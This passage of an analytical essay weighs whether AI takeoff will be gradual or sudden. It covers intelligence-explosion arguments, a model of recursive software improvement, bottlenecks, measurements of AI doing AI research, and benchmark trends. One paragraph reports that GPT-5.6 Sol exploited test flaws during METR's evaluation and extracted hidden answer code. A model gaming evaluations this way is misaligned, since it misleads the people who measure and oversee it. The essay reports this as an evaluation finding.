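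In Kokotajlo's account, the engine was the main thing that had changed. Once engines delivered enough power for their weight, inventors needed only a few years to work out the rest. He suggests that the size of a neural network and the amount of training it receives may play the same part in AI. If so, engineers can use biology to estimate how much of the key resource they will need, even though the machine they build will look nothing like the biological original.

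The example is good evidence against treating the brain's complexity as a barrier, but weaker evidence that a known quantity of computation will be enough. Samuel Langley's aeroplane had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights' that weighed only a little more, but it fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. The Wrights succeeded partly because they had learned how to control an aircraft. Engineers also knew from physics that power and weight would decide whether a machine could stay up, whereas no theory of intelligence identifies computation as the equivalent quantity.

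Birds were an even worse guide to when people would fly or how well aeroplanes would perform. They had been flying for well over a hundred million years before anyone copied them, so their example did not show when people would succeed. Their speed also did not show how fast aeroplanes would become. The aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 was already faster than almost any bird in level flight, and aeroplanes kept getting faster.

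### Does evolution move in leaps?

People who expect AI to arrive suddenly sometimes cite the uneven pace of evolution. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium. It holds that most species change little in form for most of their existence, and that larger changes come in short bursts, usually when a small population becomes isolated and forms a new species. Eldredge and Gould used the theory to explain why the fossil record so often lacks intermediate forms.

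A short burst in this theory can last tens of thousands of years. If a species takes 50,000 years to form and then survives for five million, its formation takes up 1% of its history and may fit within a single layer of rock. With one generation a year, the change would be spread over 50,000 generations, too slow to notice from one to the next. The theory describes the pattern that slow processes leave in the fossil record, and it doesn't require any offspring to differ greatly from its parents.

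John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the theory of major transitions in 1995 to answer a different question, how life became more complex. They listed eight changes in the way organisms store and pass on information, including the origin of complex cells and of human language. In many of these, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Complex cells, for instance, probably began when one simple cell started living inside another.

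Mills and colleagues report that biologists have since criticised the list for lacking a single principle. Many now reserve the term for the appearance of a new kind of individual, as when cells form an animal. Language doesn't qualify, because people who speak can still have children of their own. A powerful AI system wouldn't qualify either, unless it became part of a larger thing that reproduced as a unit. AI fits the original definition better, as a new way of storing and transmitting information, but the speed of a transition isn't part of either definition.

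Recent attempts to extend biology to AI don't fill this gap. *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (2025) argues that a small change in computing efficiency or in the connections between systems could abruptly reorganise intelligence, much as water turns to steam. It treats two worlds as separate phases, one that develops artificial general intelligence first and one that develops decentralised collective intelligence first. But nobody has found a threshold for intelligence comparable to water's measurable boiling point. The paper describes what an abrupt change might be like but gives little reason to expect one.

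Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes a more limited comparison between today's machine learning and twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which later biologists expanded by studying how organisms develop. His main complaint is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. This concerns what developers still need to invent, and would matter to a forecast of takeoff only if they solved the problem suddenly.

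A forecaster could cite the oxygenation of the atmosphere as evidence for either a gradual or a sudden AI takeoff, so calling it "sudden" tells us little. Watson puts the delay between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen at about half a billion years, because the gas first reacted with other substances at the Earth's surface. Large animals appeared more than a billion years after complex cells did. These delays resemble the history of electricity, in which a major invention had little effect until its surroundings changed. Yet in one account that Mills and colleagues discuss, oxygen overwhelmed the gases that had been absorbing it in only about 100,000 years, which geologists consider rapid.

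Converting that pace into human time doesn't help, because nothing in biology shows which conversion would apply to AI. If AI took just as long, its takeoff would last 100,000 years. But 100,000 years is about one part in 46,000 of the Earth's history, and the same share of the seventy years since AI research began is about 13 hours. For bacteria that divided once a day, 100,000 years is 36 million generations.

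## Is AI that does AI research without precedent?

Some forecasters would set aside every precedent so far, because no earlier invention could take over the work of improving itself. People designed each new ship, aeroplane and electric motor, and brains played no part in designing better brains. AI systems already do some of the research that produces the next AI systems. If they came to do all of it, better AI would do more and better research, which would improve AI further. An accelerating feedback loop of this kind is called an intelligence explosion.

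### From Good's machine to Bostrom's ratio

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

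Good's conclusion also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better still, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is 22% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop holds back the rest.

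In 2010, David Chalmers tried to supply the missing assumption by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one.

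Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, which the first section introduced, is more flexible. Suppose the machine supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises as fast as its intelligence, it grows linearly. Growth faster than exponential requires the difficulty to fall, or the effort to rise faster than the machine's intelligence. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

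The ratio shows what someone predicting an explosion has to establish, but not that the difficulty will stay low. Thorstad thinks several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty are plausible but don't support such a strong conclusion. For example, Bostrom suggests that a system could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that knowledge, and our progress from it has been limited.

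### Fermi's reactor

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. His comparison is about how a chain reaction starts, not about how far nuclear weapons later exceeded the trend in explosive power.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of fissions each fission causes. Some neutrons escape or are lost in other materials, but a larger pile loses a smaller share, so *k* rose smoothly as the team added layers. The finished pile had a *k* of about 1.0006.

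| *k* | Neutrons at the start | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 1,000 | About 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.0006 | 1,000 | About 400,000 |

A difference of about a tenth of one per cent in *k* therefore separates a reaction that fades from one that grows. Yudkowsky thinks AI research could pass a similar point, after which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size and progress can continue without people driving it.

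The reactor also shows that crossing the threshold doesn't determine the pace. Fermi's pile doubled its power about every two minutes, slowly enough for his team to control it. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons, less than 1%, that appear seconds after fission. For AI, the equivalent delay is the time needed to have an idea, test it and train a new system. If that takes months, a loop just above the threshold would accelerate over years.

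*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this idea mathematically. In its model, the threshold at which progress becomes self-amplifying depends on how the research loop works and need not come at any particular level of ability. Progress can therefore become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, or be very fast without being self-amplifying. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the whole field can cross the threshold even if no single company has.

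The main weakness of the comparison with Fermi's pile is that research usually gets harder as it goes on, while splitting the millionth nucleus was no harder than splitting the first. In the model, this increasing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

### Older technologies that helped improve themselves

Several technologies have helped to produce better versions of themselves. Around 1800, the engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very accurate screws, which made it possible to build better lathes. Programmers often use a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to compile its own next version. Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most technologies arguably have this kind of feedback, and AI has had it for a long time. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre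 at Georgetown University, notes that some observers regard the use of AI in AI research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

None of these loops led to runaway improvement. A compiler that produces faster programs can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but repeating this brings no further gain, because the faster compiler still makes the same choices. To improve it more, a programmer has to think of a better method. Faster computers helped engineers simulate new chips, but people still had to choose the designs and build the factories.

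A complete loop might still behave differently from these precedents, because in each of them people remained essential, and their number and speed didn't grow with the technology. The claim that AI is exceptional is more convincing for AI as a researcher than for AI as a tool. It might be the first invention that could do everything a researcher does and that a company could copy at will.

Even a complete loop has a rough precedent in the loop Kremer described between population and ideas, which stopped when richer people no longer had more children. But AI companies would have a strong commercial reason to keep turning better software into more AI researchers.

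### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become vastly more intelligent than people. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion require intelligence to grow by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, or to exceed ours as ours exceeds a mouse's. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take about twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so even ordinary exponential growth might be too slow to count as an explosion.

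His demand for strong evidence is fair, but how strong the evidence needs to be depends on the size of the claim. A loop that compressed five years of progress into one would be much less extraordinary than one that produced a godlike machine, and it could still leave governments very little time to respond.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond after the easy ones have been caught. In the 1950s, pharmaceutical companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AI can't avoid this problem by being a better researcher, because the cause is the dwindling supply of easy discoveries.

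Computer chips are his closest example to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end, keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research. The example also shows why progress can still accelerate when new ideas get harder to find. Research effort doubled a little over four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and the amount they did had doubled with each doubling of their transistor count, progress would have accelerated enormously. Progress in chips stayed exponential partly because better chips didn't bring that many more researchers.

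Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer with this arithmetic. The stages that engineers can't speed up limit the whole process, as they do in software development. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which software can't double quickly. The smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

Finally, he doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. Transistor counts grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess result depends partly on the scale, because Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds against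 the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad is still right that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say what they are measuring.

### A model of the loop

Davidson and his colleagues measure the efficiency of software, meaning how much a given amount of computing can achieve, rather than intelligence. Their central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They use it to compare the rising difficulty of research with the growing supply of researchers.

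Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If reaching the present level took 1,000 researcher-years and *r* is 1, the next doubling takes another 1,000, the one after that 2,000 and the one after that 4,000. Each doubling after the first takes twice as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

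If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. The next two doublings require 3,000 and 12,000 researcher-years, and since the workforce has only doubled between them, the second takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, they require about 414 and 586 researcher-years, so the second takes only about 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts with a first doubling of six months and follows ten doublings, after which software is about a thousand times as efficient.

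| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

Roodman fitted the same equation to the world economy, with *B* equal to 1 − 1/*r*. His estimate of 0.55 for *B* corresponds to an *r* of about 2.2.

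Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, much as a reaction grows or fades depending on whether *k* is above or below 1. But when *r* is close to 1, the two cases look similar for some time. The first three doublings take about 16 months if *r* is 1.2 and 22 months if it is 0.8, a difference that errors in measuring software efficiency could easily hide. Ten doublings take about three years if *r* is 1.2 and more than twelve if it is 0.8.

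The model can't hold forever, because software efficiency presumably has some limit, so *r* must eventually fall. Training a new system might also take more than eight days. The model is most useful for the first several doublings, if *r* stays roughly constant for that long.

### What is *r*?

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used a value slightly above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They also account for the size of the initial boost from automating research and for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

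A range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a loop that almost stops and one that becomes very fast. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect show why the range is so wide. If growth has been steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, since both the staff of leading companies and the supply of AI chips have grown at about that rate, so *r* depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

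| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training, all models | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All parts of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All parts of development | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate of three times a year, which puts *r* exactly at the dividing line. This is partly a coincidence of rounding, so it isn't good evidence that real progress is exactly at that line. But the table does show that switching between published estimates is enough to change whether the simple model accelerates.

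These estimates all come from years when companies were also greatly increasing the computing power they used. If part of the progress came from larger experiments, the figures overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, which require chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of its products and 90% for experiments and other development. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, most of them might be waiting to run experiments.

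How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when replacement is easy. The table shows how research output would change if the supply of researchers grew a thousandfold while computing stayed fixed, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
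|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | About 500 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

In the last case, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the output. Small differences in how research works therefore matter more than the number of AI researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, researchers and computing were substitutes, which favours an explosion. A second version accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as the leading models grow. In that version the two were complements, each of little use without the other, which favours a stall. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

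The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing, and more efficient software lets them run more tests on the same chips. If they have to test each idea at full size, they can test far fewer. Historical data may not settle this, because human researchers have been scarce and expensive compared with the AI researchers in the forecast, so companies have had less reason to work out how to replace computing with large amounts of careful thought.

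Researchers have also found that many past improvements to algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm is useless without more computing for training. In that case, automated research might produce many excellent ideas that nobody could use until more chips arrived. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because companies were building large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

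### The slowest tasks

Computing is only one possible bottleneck. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, examines how automation has affected the American economy. Jones and Tonetti find that automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who become more productive slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks that remain with people then limit overall growth. In their model, automation extends to research as well as the production of goods. Growth accelerates, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

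A project's "weak links", the slow stages that still depend on people, are a good reason to expect only small gains from partial automation. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few manual stages, so progress can look modest until shortly before it becomes very fast.

Past automation always left some tasks to people, so it is a poor guide to full automation. If an AI system could do every part of AI research, human work would no longer limit the pace, though the system would still need chips and electricity. Improving AI software also involves fewer physical steps than growing a whole economy, so it could happen much faster than economic growth does in the model.

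Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate case that they consider very likely, in which AI helps with some parts of AI development much more than others. This produces a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI can't improve hold back the rest. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

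They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad abilities that affect the economy. AI learns most easily where a program can check the answer, which includes much of AI research but excludes much ordinary work. The loop could therefore accelerate in mathematics and software while the rest of the economy changed slowly. A very good optimizer might later find a method that lets AI learn unfamiliar jobs quickly, and the acceleration would then spread to other work.

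### Where the loop stands

Most evidence on the share of AI research that AI now does comes from the companies that develop AI. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of Anthropic's research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without a human in the loop. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

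Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning AI collaborated with people or led them. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The rise is striking, but the number is Anthropic's own and comes from a prototype based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could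 be higher, because AI also speeds up some of the remaining work. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

Anthropic has met one of the bottlenecks that the theory predicts. Claude produces so much code that human review has become the slowest stage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has also considered whether shortages of energy or chips could stall progress, but The Decoder reports that it thinks this unlikely because it has not seen progress flatten so far.

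Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether the loop could keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that sustained acceleration would require each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

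They put the actual gain at about 9% per point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in early 2026, while studies of the systems available in early 2025, which scored sixteen points lower, found no clear benefit. A gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold over sixteen points. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

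Both numbers are very uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because engineers reported it themselves and labour is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But the threshold may also be too high, because it is based on algorithms improving threefold a year. With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, below the 9% figure. The safest reading is that the evidence doesn't show a self-sustaining acceleration but doesn't rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

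Progress can continue below the threshold because companies are still adding people and chips, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of both. But the supply of these outside inputs could also fail. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, gives a much more urgent assessment. It summarises a paper by Alan Chan and many co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper argues that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper finds preliminary evidence that the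 feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

The support of senior people at competing companies is informative because they can see unpublished results, but it is hard to weigh because outsiders can't check those results. The paper's current figures for automation come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they don't independently confirm the companies' claims. According to an Axios report relayed in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the co-authors accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

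The paper proposes that governments place auditors inside AI companies and require the companies to report how much research is done by AI, how fast AI is improving and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data. They found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper version would use AI for the extra labour, which would directly measure how much more research gets done when a company adds AI researchers but no chips.

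## Has AI progress so far been smooth, and how have forecasts of it fared?

AI's own past is the closest reference class for its future. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in chess or image recognition, but those are single skills, and its study ended before there were chatbots that will attempt almost any task. Most of the broader measures researchers have built since then show fairly steady progress that sped up in 2024, although scores on individual tests often go from near zero to near perfect within months.

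### A combined score

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't simply average raw test scores, because the tests differ in difficulty and developers don't all run the same ones. Epoch AI instead uses a statistical model that estimates how able each AI system is and how hard each test is. In a similar index for mathematics, which it describes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

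1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists some of the systems that set a new record.

| System | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
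| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The margin of error for recent systems is about three points either way, which equals two to three months of progress.

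The arrival of reasoning models is the largest irregularity in the series. Between June and December 2024 the record rose by 12.7 points, about as much as non-reasoning models gained in two years. That is well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The jump also didn't give OpenAI a long lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than the reasoning models OpenAI had released four months earlier.

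Epoch tested how well eight curves predicted results on four measures of ability over the following six months. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed once in 2024 or began a longer acceleration.

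The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

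*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI system. The system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the human working time at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon may take only a few minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

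METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the newest systems can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. That is also about tenfold a year, so the faster pace has continued on this measure.

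The error bars are very wide. METR's first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. By May, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

The measure becomes unreliable near its ceiling. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, and the longest tasks in the set take eight hours. If the system completes 80% of those, its odds are 4 to 1, and its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is 32 hours. If it completes 90%, its odds are 9 to 1 and its horizon is 72 hours. If the set has only ten eight-hour tasks, one more success is enough to move the horizon from 32 to 72 hours. A sudden leap in measured horizons could therefore come from a handful of tasks.

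Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had examined with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, which should raise the limit on the horizons it can measure for a while.

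The horizon grows exponentially and the index grows linearly, but they describe much the same progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts the fastest forecasts, gives the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon for 80% success. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that the horizon grows about sevenfold annually. Neither scale is more correct. *General capability* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse, and that the intervals on Epoch's index depend on its modelling assumptions. Linear growth on the index therefore can't rule out acceleration in something people care about, such as the number of useful discoveries.

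### Has progress sped up again?

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to its internal data, and METR published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

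This is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

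The acceleration also looks smaller across the whole industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that models from all developers are improving at 1.4 times the earlier rate. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times Epoch's figure of 14. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

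Because companies don't release all their models immediately, public progress can look smooth while progress inside a company speeds up, or look sudden when a company releases several months of work at once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

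Even if METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's faster progress isn't a discontinuity. Anthropic would have made about two years of progress in one, over a series of models, putting it roughly a year ahead of its old trend. The change of pace is important if it continues.

### Tests and real work

Companies have begun to publish how well AI works for their own researchers, which is a useful check on the benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents' estimated success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

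Naam argues that these records contradict the well-known charts. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

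How slowly it grew depends on the success rate we choose. If we assume typical lengths of three and six hours for OpenAI's two groups of tasks and fit a curve like METR's, we get these rough horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The 80% figures in the table are less certain than the 50% figures because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents different work as the agents improved.

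Reliability matters most where nobody checks the result. A researcher can discard a failed attempt and try again, so a system that succeeds half the time may already speed up a laboratory. An employer who wants a system to handle customers' accounts unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80%. The same improvement could therefore change AI research quickly and most other work slowly.

Judgment is another weak point. In METR's November update, METR's researchers scored new evaluations designed by AI systems and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

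### Why single tests jump

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar, abstract puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this figure comes from the foundation's neutral software, and that the same model scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, when run with software tailored to OpenAI's system.

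The rise looks less abrupt when the foundation's July score of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 is included. AI Impacts' method can't measure the jump, because it compares a jump with the long-term trend before it, and this test is only six months old.

Steady improvement can produce a rise this fast. On the curve that underlies Epoch's mathematics index, a test score goes from 5% to 95% as ability rises by 5.9/*a* points, where *a* measures how sharply the test separates systems. If *a* is 1, that takes about six points, or five months at 14 points a year. If *a* is 0.2, it takes 29 points, or about two years. An index smooths these rises because it combines tests of different difficulty. While scores on one test rise quickly, those on easier tests have already levelled off and those on harder tests are still near zero.

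The same question arose earlier in a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 were nearly useless at three-digit addition and subtraction, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

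Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of the jumps. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two harsh scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct string of digits, it improved smoothly. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

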